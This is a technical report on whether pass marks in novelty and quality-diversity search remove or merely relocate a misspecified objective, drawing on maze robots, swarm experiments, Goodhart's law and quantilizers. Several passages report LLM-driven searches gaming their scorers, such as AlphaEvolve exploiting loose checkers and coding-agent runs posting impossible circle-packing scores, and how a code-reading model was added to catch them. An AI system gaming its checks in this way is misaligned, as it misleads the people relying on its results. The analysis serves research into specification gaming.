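# Competence thresholds in searches for variety: do they remove a misspecified objective or only move it?

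## Searching for variety with a pass mark

Novelty search is an automated search method that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. Researchers first used it to evolve controllers for simulated robots, and related methods now help to write computer programs and build mathematical objects. Being different does not make a candidate useful, so designers often add a gate, which is a pass mark that a candidate must reach before it earns credit for being different. Researchers also call this a competence threshold or a minimal criterion. A gate keeps out obviously useless candidates, but it makes the search depend on whatever the pass mark measures, so a badly specified objective may survive in the pass mark.

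Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a case of novelty without competence. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of other robots. When they removed two of the walls, a robot could drive out of the maze and stop anywhere on the empty ground beyond. Every new stopping place counted as novel, though reaching it took almost no skill at getting round walls. Novelty search solved this open maze in 5 runs out of 100. A conventional search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in only 2, so robots leaving the maze was not the only difficulty.

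The obvious fix is to credit a robot for a new stopping place only if it also shows some competence, for instance by staying inside the maze. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) had already proposed novelty search with a minimal criterion and tried it in two mazes.

### Evolution, novelty and the archive

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, each built from a genome, which may be a list of numbers or a piece of code. It copies some of them with changes (mutation), sometimes mixes two parents (crossover), tests the offspring and gives each a score called fitness. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which N parents produce B offspring and the best N of the combined N + B go on to the next round.

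The changes need not be random. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a large language model rewrites the more promising programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores the new programs. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the launch announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

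Novelty search keeps this loop and replaces the fitness score. The designer first picks a behaviour description: the few numbers by which the search decides how different two candidates are. For the maze robot these are the two coordinates of its stopping place. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the space of behaviours. Written out from the formula in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), that is

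ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, v₁) + d(x, v₂) + … + d(x, vₖ)]

where v₁ to vₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour lies closest to that of x, and d is the distance between two behaviour descriptions. The designer fixes k in advance. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 1 and 4 units away scores 2. A robot with neighbours at 10, 12 and 14 units scores 12, and is much more likely to breed. The neighbours come from the current population and from the archive, the stored collection of past candidates. In Lehman and Stanley's version a candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a set minimum, and it stays there, which discourages the search from going back over old ground.

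Novelty search solved Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, with its walls intact, in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in only 3, about as often as random selection, which solved it in 4. The maze contains dead ends that stop close to the goal, and a search that rewards closeness fills up with robots stuck in them. Novelty search's success depended on the behaviour description. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze could look identical, and novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

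### Fixed gates and local competition

Pure novelty search gives the designer no way to say beforehand what is good and what is bad. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018), in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, argue that some push towards quality becomes necessary when the space of candidates has no bounds, or when the measure of difference is unrelated to the behaviour the designer wants. The open maze is an example of an unbounded space.

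A fixed gate supplies the push by withholding credit:

score(x) = ρ(x) if M(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here M(x) is the candidate's measured quality, the score used by the gate, and τ is the pass mark. Two equally novel candidates that pass earn the same credit, regardless of how far their scores exceed τ.

The pass mark can also change during the search. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) sets it at a chosen percentile of the current generation's fitness scores, so it rises and falls with those scores. Other designs use a yes-or-no test. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) gives priority in breeding to candidates that meet a success condition. It describes choosing this condition, the fitness score and the behaviour description as the main difficulty in designing such a search.

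Local competition adds quality differently, by making similar candidates compete with one another. It is the usual mechanism in quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of candidates that are both different from one another and good. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features of interest, and the algorithm divides the range of those features into cells. In one of their examples performance is a robot's speed, and the features are its height, its weight and the energy it uses per metre. At each round the algorithm:

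1. picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate in it;
2. measures the copy's features, which decide the cell it belongs to, and its performance;
3. stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, which it then discards.

A short, light robot therefore never has to outrun a tall, heavy one. The archive records what the search has found and supplies the parents of new candidates. Novelty search with local competition, an older, related method, doesn't use cells. It scores each candidate on its novelty and, separately, on how many of its nearest neighbours it outperforms.

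Exceeding a fixed gate's pass mark gives a candidate no further advantage, whereas in MAP-Elites the better candidate keeps the cell. But MAP-Elites on its own has no minimum standard, because an empty cell accepts its first occupant however bad it is. A designer who wants a minimum has to put a gate in front of the cells.

Current systems do this. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for rules for choosing which stored intermediate results a language model should discard. A new program must first pass a staged series of checks, then beat the program already in its cell. Cells group programs by length and by how much their code differs. AlphaEvolve itself may work similarly, but according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), its developers mention MAP-Elites as an inspiration for its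 database and give no further details.

### When the score and the aim come apart

Each of these methods uses a score as a proxy for something the designer cares about, which this report calls true quality. Misspecification is a gap between what a search measures or rewards and what its designer wants. In the suggested repair for the open maze, for example, a gate that checks only whether the robot stayed inside would pass a robot that never moved. That robot is a false pass, meaning a candidate that clears the gate without having the quality the gate is meant to test for.

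Some false passes are accidents, as when a noisy test happens to come out well once. Testing the candidate again will usually expose these. An exploit is a repeatable way of getting a false pass, such as using a flaw in simulated physics to move faster, so repeating the same test will not expose it.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, a search method that uses language models, sometimes exploited loopholes instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was a checker that tested a global condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, at only a finite set of points. A function can pass that test and still be negative between the points.

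*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which searches looked for programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best valid total in the paper's comparison is about 2.636. Without an extra check, searches using the more capable of two models recorded scores above 10 billion. The searches kept some variety through separate sub-populations, but their goal was to maximize the score. They therefore show how badly a score can fail when a search maximizes it, but not that rewarding variety causes the failure.

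The general tendency has a name. Goodhart's law, after a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people optimise it or select on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as an effect that amplifies misspecification: a gap that did little harm before selection can do a great deal after it. A classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, separates four mechanisms:

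- Regressional: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so selecting on the measure also selects for its errors. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal among ordinary cases and stops doing so among unusual ones.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other, so raising the measure may leave the goal where it was.
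- Adversarial: somebody sets out to game the measure.

How much damage selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which measured quality M is true quality G plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of true quality, then among the highest-scoring candidates a higher score goes with lower true quality.

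That result concerns the very top of the scale, and a fixed gate does not push candidates there. With a gate set at 2.5, a packing program that scored 10 billion would earn no more than a legitimate program that scored 2.6. This is a point in favour of gates. The worry about them must instead be that a reward for novelty pushes behaviour into regions where nobody has checked whether the score is still meaningful.

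### The claim in three steps

Relocation is the claim that a gate moves the misspecification into the gate's own measure rather than removing it. The claim has three steps, each of which can fail separately.

1. Above the gate the search rewards only variety, so nothing holds quality up.
2. The pressure for variety gathers candidates in the places where the gate measures badly.
3. Any replacement gate meets the same fate.

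If step 1 means only that the search does not reward extra quality, it is nearly true by construction for a fixed gate. That does not show that quality actually falls. In the walled maze, the search solved the task almost every time without any reward for quality. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) explains results like this by alignment, the degree to which finding new behaviour also tends to lead to better behaviour. A robot that keeps reaching new places inside a closed maze must sooner or later reach the exit. The paper adds that most published quality-diversity work uses behaviour descriptions without this property, because the variety people want (different body shapes, say) usually has no such link to performance. Evidence against step 1 would be a gated search in which true quality stays well above the pass mark, or keeps rising, without being rewarded. This evidence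 would be stronger if the behaviour description were not aligned with the goal. Step 1 as worded does not apply to local competition, which keeps rewarding measured quality. But that reward also makes local competition more exposed to Goodhart's law, because a candidate with a falsely high score keeps its cell until another candidate scores higher.

The overall argument depends mostly on step 2. There are often more ways to fail at a task than to succeed, so behaviours that wrongly meet the pass mark may be more varied than competent ones. Once the archive holds the common competent behaviours, another of the same kind scores low for novelty, while a false pass unlike anything in the archive scores high, so the search selects it to reproduce.

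A test of step 2 compares the share of false passes among candidates that clear the gate when the search selects for novelty with the share when selection above the same gate is random. If the two shares are equal, or if the share under novelty selection does not tend to grow as the search goes on, step 2 is wrong for that case. Finding some false passes in the archive is not enough to support step 2, because any imperfect gate lets some through, even when candidates are drawn at random.

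The comparison requires an estimate of true quality that the search does not use. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that battle inside a simulated computer memory. It fills its archive using one fitness score, but estimates true quality by testing the results against a fixed set of human-written opponents that the search never meets. Such a held-out test can also be wrong, but the search has had no chance to select for its errors.

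Step 3 is a universal claim, so a single gate that kept false passes rare, however long and hard the search ran, would refute it. It could also be partly wrong: if each repair leaves fewer or less harmful false passes than the last, the error moves but also shrinks, and a designer might reasonably settle for that.

In the circle-packing study, Ishibashi and colleagues made one such repair by adding a second gate, a language model that reads each program's code and rejects those that appear to exploit the scoring. It flagged between 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, depending on the set-up, and none of the weaker model's. The impossible totals disappeared, and the best recorded scores returned to 2.631 and 2.636. The second gate is also an imperfect measure, and the model that read the code was the weaker of the two. Each set-up had two runs, which is too little searching to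 tell whether the stronger model would eventually have written programs that got past the second gate as well.

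## A worked model of what a pass mark does to a search for variety

One line sums up a gated search:

maximise ρ(x) subject to M(x) ≥ τ

As before, ρ is novelty, M is measured quality and τ is the pass mark. The line does not include true quality, and it uses M only once per candidate, to decide whether the candidate passes.

Evolutionary diversity optimisation, a branch of optimisation research, applies the same objective to whole sets. *Analysis of Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation for Permutation Problems* (2021) defines the task as finding a fixed number of solutions that all meet a quality threshold and differ from one another as much as possible. *Coevolutionary Pareto Diversity Optimization* (2022) describes an algorithm that accepts a new solution only if it meets the threshold, then discards whichever member of the set adds least to the diversity, regardless of quality. The algorithm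 can therefore discard an excellent solution that resembles two others and keep an unusual one that barely passed.

A small artificial model shows what follows from such an objective. Its figures are illustrative, and some of the conclusions reverse when they change.

### Crowding at the pass mark

Suppose d numbers describe each design, so that every design is a point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Measured quality is 1 minus the distance from the centre. A gate at 0.5 admits the designs within 0.5 of the centre. Those with quality between 0.5 and 0.55 lie in a thin outer shell, between 0.45 and 0.5 from the centre.

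The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. The part of the passing region that lies inside the shell's inner edge is therefore (0.45/0.5)^d, or 0.9^d, and the shell holds the rest:

share of passing designs with quality 0.5 to 0.55 = 1 − 0.9^d

| Numbers describing a design (d) | Share of passing designs in the shell | Average quality of passing designs | Average quality with no gate |
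|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.51 | 0.02 |

With 50 numbers, almost every passing design is barely good enough. This is because there are far more mediocre designs than good ones, and a search that spreads evenly finds them in that proportion. Nothing has pushed the designs away from the centre. The last column also shows how much the gate raises average quality, which would be 0.02 in 50 dimensions without it.

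The calculation assumes that the search spreads evenly over whatever passes. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* supports this assumption by arguing that novelty search, run for long enough, behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. Some measures of diversity crowd the designs even closer to the pass mark. If the search maximises the total distance between members of a set, the total increases as members move outward, so every member ends up at the edge of the permitted region with a quality of exactly 0.5, however few dimensions there are.

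Designers seldom measure novelty in 50 dimensions, though. A robot's controller may have hundreds of parameters, but its behaviour description has only two or three numbers. The novelty reward then spreads candidates over those few numbers and does not depend on any others. If the behaviour description uses two of the ball's 50 coordinates, and the other 48 stay close to the centre, only 19% of designs fall in the shell, compared with 27% if it uses three.

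But something has to keep the other 48 coordinates near the centre. Local competition does this, but a fixed gate doesn't. With a fixed gate, random mutation tends to carry them outwards, because most of the passing volume lies there. If they drift freely, more than 99% of the designs end up in the shell again, because of mutation rather than the reward for variety.

An experiment by Charity, Rajesh and colleagues (2020), reported in *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI*, allows a rough check on crowding. They built a simplified version of the computer game The Sims, in which an evolutionary search furnishes a room for a simulated person. Each of 70 objects affects needs such as hunger, energy and hygiene. A room's score is the total of six needs at the end of the simulation, divided by the maximum possible, or 0 if the person dies. They compared novelty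 search with no gate, a gate at 0.1 and a gate at 0.2. Each version had 20 runs of 100,000 rooms.

| | No gate | Gate at 0.1 | Gate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the final population | 0.033 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Average best score | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Novel rooms found per run | 181 | 63 | 62 |

The gates raised the average score four- to fivefold and cut the number of novel rooms by about two thirds. The averages are close to the pass mark and far below the scores of the best rooms, as they would be if rooms crowded near the mark, and doubling the mark raised the average by only 0.023. But failing rooms count as 0 and pull the averages down, which weakens this evidence. With the gate at 0.2, the average is below the pass mark, so some rooms must have failed, and we can't tell from the averages alone how tightly the passing rooms bunch together.

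Crowding affected the typical room but not the best ones. No version rewarded raising the score above 0.2, yet the best rooms reached about 0.57, compared with 0.63 for a simple search that kept a change only when it raised the score. Crowding therefore matters a good deal to someone who wants to use the whole collection, and much less to someone who wants only the best room.

### How a rare exploit can fill the archive

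So far measured quality and true quality have been the same. Now suppose they can differ. A designer draws 1,000 designs at random. Of these, 100 pass because they are competent, 1 passes through an exploit, and the rest fail, so exploits make up about 1% of the designs that pass.

Next, the model sorts behaviours into cells, as MAP-Elites does. Competent designs can reach 200 cells, and variations on the exploit can reach 800 others. If the search fills all 1,000 cells, 80% of them hold exploits. The rarity of the exploit affects only how long the search takes to find the first one. After that, the search can produce more by copying and altering it.

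Exploits' share of the archive also grows as the search goes on. If the competent cells fill first, exploits make up 20% of the archive when 250 cells are full, 50% at 400 cells and 80% at the end. In that case, every design that earns credit for opening a new cell from the 201st onwards is an exploit. This matches step 2 of the relocation claim, which predicts that the pressure for variety gathers candidates where the gate measures badly.

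If the exploit opens only 5 cells and the other figures stay the same, the problem nearly disappears. The search ends with 5 exploits among 205 occupied cells, or 2.4%. That is still more than the 1% among random passers, but few designers would worry about it. With 2 cells, the share would stay at about 1%.

The general condition compares two ratios. Let c and e be the numbers of competent and exploiting designs among random passers, and C and E the numbers of cells that each kind can fill. Filling the cells raises the share of exploits only if

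E/C > e/c

In the first case E/C is 4 and e/c is 0.01. So whether a search for variety makes an exploit worse depends on how many different-looking behaviours the exploit allows compared with competence, and on how often each turns up by chance.

A search that maximises the score has the opposite weakness. It ends on the exploit whenever the exploit scores highest, even if the exploit allows only one behaviour. A maximiser will therefore end on an exploit that scores 10 billion and opens 5 cells, though that exploit takes up only 2.4% of the gated archive. If another exploit only just clears the mark but opens 800 cells, it fills most of the gated archive, while a maximiser will choose a better-scoring competent design. Local competition is open to both kinds of failure. Suppose the exploit can also produce the 200 competent behaviours and scores higher at each of them. Under local competition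 it takes those cells too, leaving nothing else in the archive.

There is some reason to expect exploits to be varied. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit faulty rewards, notes that reward signals become very unreliable and trivial to exploit once optimisation moves into regions for which the designers had little data. Novelty search moves towards regions where its own archive has few entries. These are often the same regions, but not always, because a behaviour can be new to the archive and familiar to whoever designed the gate. Many exploits are also narrow, with a single trick that produces the same behaviour every time.

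The choice of behaviour description also affects the count. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that an overly detailed description can make the search concentrate on regions irrelevant to the task. In the cell example, the designer might add a feature with ten levels, such as a robot's angle to the ground. If every competent robot stands upright, competent designs still fill 200 cells. But if the exploit works at any angle, its 5 cells become 50, and its share of the archive rises from 2.4% to 20%, although neither the gate nor the exploit has changed.

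### Random choice above the gate

A designer could drop the reward for novelty and pick at random from whatever passes. That puts a ceiling on the damage. For any bad outcome B,

P(B given a pass) = P(B and a pass) / P(a pass) ≤ P(B) / P(a pass)

If one design in ten passes, no bad outcome can become more than ten times as likely as it was among random designs. In the example, 101 designs in 1,000 pass, so the most any outcome's frequency can increase is by a factor of 9.9. The exploit's frequency increases by that full amount, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101, because the exploit always passes.

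This is the idea behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed in a 2016 paper as a safer design for powerful AI systems. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is a tenth, the expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be under the base distribution, and if q is a hundredth, at most 100 times. A gate works the same way if the choice among passing candidates follows the base distribution, except that it fixes the pass mark rather than the fraction that passes.

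Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee formally. If the score leaves out a loss that averages k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. The simple form of the result requires that the score never understate a design's true worth. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitating the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

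Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score rewarded the wrong behaviour. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel. In all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the score gamed it, and quantilizers did better on the true objective. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of human demonstrations did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Choosing at random above a mark was clearly safer than maximising, but the mark itself helped in only one of the three tasks.

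The inequality sets a ceiling only while the search picks passing designs in proportion to how often they occur at random, and a reward for novelty is meant to change those proportions. In the example with 800 exploit cells, if cells within each group are equally common, each exploit cell goes from 1 in 800,000 random designs to a thousandth of the archive, an 800-fold increase. Each competent cell goes from 1 in 2,000 to the same thousandth, which only doubles its share. Exploits as a whole go from 0.1% of random designs to 80% of the archive, whereas random choice among designs that pass the same gate could have raised them to at most 1%.

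No larger ceiling replaces the old one, because the rarer a behaviour is at random, the bigger the factor by which an evenly filled archive over-represents it. More generally, in Carey's account of Taylor's theorems, the guarantee weakens the more a strategy overweights any action relative to the base distribution, and it disappears if the strategy takes an action that the base distribution never takes. After thousands of generations of mutation, a search can easily reach designs that random drawing would practically never produce.

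Random choice also loses much of its protection when a search repeats it. Suppose the search picks at random from the passing designs, mutates them, applies the gate again and repeats. If one in ten designs passes each round, the ceiling after three rounds is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly. So the bound, though strong for a single draw from a fixed pool, is weak for a long evolutionary run, whether or not the run selects for novelty.

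In a discussion under *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the same theorems, a reader asked whether the lesson was to fight Goodhart's law with pass/fail grading, and gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The reply was that the theorem applies if a school picks at random among teachers above some mark and the pool contains a limited amount of faked performance. If the teachers respond to the mark, all of them may exploit the test as far as they can, and there is no longer any reason to think the faking is limited. An evolutionary search also changes its pool, because each generation descends from whatever earned credit in the previous one.

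According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on faulty rewards in language models, what a constraint can guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. A gate controls the measured score. Quantilizers also limit how far the choice departs from a base distribution, and their guarantee comes from that limit.

### Raising the pass mark

When bad designs get through, whether raising the mark helps depends on the errors. In the model M = G + ξ, suppose true quality G and the error ξ are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores exactly 4 then has an expected true quality of 2, because true quality and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

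| Pass mark | Expected true quality exactly at the mark | Share of random designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 1 in 13 |
| 4 | 2 | about 1 in 430 |
| 6 | 3 | about 1 in 90,000 |

On average, half of a high score is error, but raising the mark still raises expected true quality. The gain is smaller when errors are larger. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 rather than 1, a candidate at a mark of 4 has an expected true quality of only 0.8. Raising the mark also means fewer designs pass, so the ceiling on bad outcomes under random choice loosens from a factor of 13 to 430 and then to 90,000, as the last column shows.

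Exploits produce a different kind of error. Suppose the gate measures 999 designs in 1,000 perfectly and gives the remaining one a false score high enough to clear any mark the designer would consider. True quality follows the same bell curve as before, and exploits are no better or worse than other designs on average. The designs that pass have an average true quality of 2.27 with a mark of 2, 1.89 with a mark of 3, and 0.13 with a mark of 4. The average falls because a higher mark rejects more of the accurately scored designs but none of the exploits. At a mark of 4, only about 3 designs in 100,000 pass on merit, while 100 in 100,000 pass because of a false score.

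Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Most of their paper concerns the training of language models, but two of the theorems cover the choice of any candidate whose measured quality exceeds a mark. They note that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. As the mark rises without limit, the average true quality of the passing candidates falls back to the average for all candidates if these conditions hold:

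- true quality and error are independent, and true quality has a finite average;
- the error is heavy-tailed in a particular sense, called subexponential: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large by itself;
- very high true quality is sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Formally, for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) must shrink to 0 as t grows.

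Under the companion theorem, average true quality grows without limit as the pass mark rises, provided that error and true quality are independent, true quality has no upper limit, and the chance of an error falls fast enough as its size grows, as it does for a bell curve.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay version of the work, explains the difference. Under a bell curve, each further step towards the extreme is much less likely than the one before, so a high total most likely combines moderate quality with moderate error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, each further step is only slightly less likely, so a high total most likely comes almost entirely from one source, which is error if errors have the heavier tail.

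A commenter on the essay objected to the word "catastrophic", since the outcome is only as bad as making no selection at all. For a pass mark that is still a failure, because its whole purpose was to keep out ordinary candidates. Assuming independence also makes the pass mark look better in one way, because it rules out the possibility that high scores go with worse than average quality. Another commenter called the assumption implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces, where the error depends on how somebody produced the high score.

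Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and give an example of how much this matters. True quality follows the standard bell curve. Error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre candidates, those with a true quality between −1 and 1, and is 0 for everyone else. Although the best candidates now have smaller errors than in the well-behaved case, mediocre candidates with lucky errors outnumber the truly excellent by more than 500 to 1 at a mark of 4. As the mark rises, the average true quality of the candidates that pass levels off. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but working through the example gives 1, because the candidates that pass are increasingly those at the top of the mediocre range.

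They also examined two reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's text. The smaller one scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one scored random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the tests on random sequences was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences produced only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring about the size of the errors, but they do not settle whether the errors are independent of quality. In earlier experiments, optimising hard against small reward models had lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains this.

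Both theorems assume a random choice among passing candidates. Under a reward for novelty, the result depends instead on how errors are distributed over behaviours, which can be much worse than their distribution over designs. For example, exploits might make up 0.1% of designs but account for 80% of the cells. Raising the mark can then make matters worse even sooner. If a higher mark rules out half of the 200 competent cells and none of the 800 exploit cells, the exploits' share of a full archive rises from 80% to 89%.

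## Robots in mazes: the first searches with a minimal criterion

Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search in their 2010 paper *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. It adds to novelty search a requirement that candidates must meet. They took the idea from biology. An animal has to survive and reproduce, but it doesn't have to be the best at anything, and living things have found a vast number of ways to do both. They wanted an algorithm that would likewise look for many ways of meeting one requirement.

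Unlike ordinary novelty search, the algorithm scores a failing robot zero and replaces its behaviour description with a dummy value, so where the robot stopped has no effect on how novel other robots look.

Until some robot meets the criterion, every score is zero and the search picks parents at random. If random robots hardly ever meet it, the designer has to seed the population with a genome that an earlier search evolved to do so. The whole population then descends from that genome, so if the earlier search met the criterion through an exploit, the novelty search begins with that exploit in every genome.

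Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two tasks. In the first, the robot met the criterion if it ended its run inside an open maze. In the second, the maze had two points to reach, and the robot met the criterion by reaching the first. They compared the gated search with ordinary novelty search and with a search that rewarded progress towards the goal, giving each method 100 runs of 500,000 evaluations, where an evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze. According to the summary in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, the gated search found solutions more consistently than either alternative. The paper also reports similar results for competing populations in a different task, from a 2012 master's thesis by Kirkpatrick.

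### Why these gates left little to exploit

Both criteria depend on the robot's position, which the simulator tracks exactly. A robot outside the maze cannot register as inside it, so the search could exploit almost nothing in the measurement.

The first criterion was still a very poor test of navigation, since it passed robots that never moved. These robots did no harm because they all stopped in the same place, so only the first was novel, and they could fill only one cell in the earlier model. To count as novel, later robots had to stop somewhere new inside the maze, and eventually the only new places left were behind walls. The criterion measured no skill, but it ruled out the easy supply of new stopping places outside the maze, as an outer wall would have. If the behaviour description had included the robot's final heading, however, a robot spinning on the spot could have filled many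 cells.

The second criterion is a better test, since a robot has to navigate to reach the first point. But it is also harder for random robots to meet, which makes the starting problem worse.

Neither experiment can show whether a population crowds just above the pass mark, as the shell calculation predicted for graded scores, because a yes-or-no gate has no such region. The gate checks only whether a robot is inside the maze, so one that stops a centimetre inside the boundary passes just as one in the middle does. The robots that pass still differ in how well they navigate, but the gate doesn't measure this.

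Lehman and Stanley warned that a minimal criterion needs as much care as a fitness function. The 2013 swarm paper describes two of the dangers. A criterion rules out part of the search space, which may exclude some kinds of solution. If the criterion is very strict, most mutations of a passing robot will produce robots that fail, and the search wastes its evaluations on them.

### A fixed gate that never opened

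Gomes (2012), in *Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search*, tested fixed pass marks of 0.03, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20 on a graded score. In the task, five simulated robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one robot at a time, and they used more energy when they moved faster. The three higher marks produced the starting problem. The search never found a swarm that passed, so it remained a random search, and its best score averaged 0.065. With a mark of 0.03, the search started but did slightly worse than novelty search with no pass mark.

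The scoring formula in the 2013 version of the task suggests why:

score = 0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy, as a share of capacity)

A swarm whose robots all run out of energy can score at most 0.1, and in practice it scores much less. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 therefore effectively required at least one robot to survive to the end of a trial. Only about 1% of random controllers achieved this in any of ten trials.

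The low gate had a different fault. It could pass a swarm that stayed still and reject one that searched for the station. In the 2013 version, each robot starts with 1,000 units of energy, and a trial lasts 250 seconds. A motionless robot uses 5 units a second and one at full speed uses 10. A swarm that never finds the station lasts 200 seconds and scores 0.04 if its robots stay still. If they search at full speed, it lasts 100 seconds and scores 0.02. A gate at 0.03 would pass the motionless swarm and reject any unsuccessful swarm that drove at more than a third of full speed.

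If the 2012 settings were similar, this gate favoured standing still, which is a reliable way to pass but makes a robot less likely to find the station. Searches that maximised the score had the same weakness. In the 2013 experiments, 10 of 30 such runs never produced a swarm in which at least one robot consistently survived, and some of those 10 had settled on robots that barely moved.

### A gate that rises with the population

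Gomes's solution was a gate that starts at the lowest possible score, so that everything passes, and then rises as the population improves. The method is called progressive minimal criteria novelty search. In each generation it finds the score v below which a chosen percentage of the population falls, and updates the pass mark τ:

new τ = old τ + S × (v − old τ) if v is higher than the old τ; otherwise τ stays the same.

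S, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the gate follows the population's scores. Gomes mostly used the median score for v and 0.25 for S. If the gate is at 0.20 and the median is 0.40, the gate moves a quarter of the way, to 0.25. If the median stays at 0.40, the gate next moves to 0.2875. If the median falls below the gate, the gate does not move.

Failing swarms are also treated differently from failing robots in the 2010 version. They receive no credit, but they can still enter the archive if their behaviour is new enough. A good swarm may therefore count as less novel because it resembles an earlier failing one.

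The rising gate worked well in the charging task. When behaviour was described by two numbers, the count of surviving robots and their average energy, the best gated swarms in the 2012 experiments kept four or five robots alive, compared with three for ungated novelty search. Gomes watched some of the successful swarms and saw that in some, a robot left the station when another arrived, while in others, robots circled nearby until their energy ran low and then went in to charge. These swarms were sharing the station as the designer intended, not just finding a way to raise the score.

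In the 2013 experiments, with runs of 400 generations, ungated novelty search did about as well as the gated version on the same two-number description. The gate made a clear difference when the description also included the robots' average speed and their distance from the station. Swarms can easily vary in speed and distance without keeping any robot alive, and the ungated search mostly explored swarms with one survivor or none. The gated search reached significantly higher scores over 30 runs and still found the same broad range of behaviours. In the 2012 experiments, the gated search found an even broader range than novelty search alone. Gomes's explanation is that new behaviours are easier to find among bad swarms than among good ones, so a search without a gate stays among the bad ones and misses much of the variety among good ones.

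That explanation supports part of the relocation claim, since it describes a search for variety drifting towards incompetence. But here the gate was able to correct the drift because the score was mostly the number of surviving robots, which was very close to what the designer wanted.

Gomes argues that the fitness score doesn't affect selection among candidates that pass, because only their novelty counts. This is true within a single generation, but over many generations a threshold that follows the median keeps denying credit to roughly the worse half of the population, which strongly rewards measured quality. The success of a rising threshold is therefore weak evidence about whether quality holds up above a fixed one.

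A rising gate is also more exposed to Goodhart's law than a fixed one. Suppose that swarms that do the task as intended score 0.6, swarms that use an exploit score 0.9, and the gate is at 0.5. Once more than half the population uses the exploit, the median is 0.9. With S at 0.25, the gate rises to 0.6 and then to 0.675, so after two generations every swarm that does the task as intended fails. If the gate were fixed at 0.5, those swarms would keep earning credit, as would the ones that use the exploit.

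### An accurate measurement can still make a bad gate

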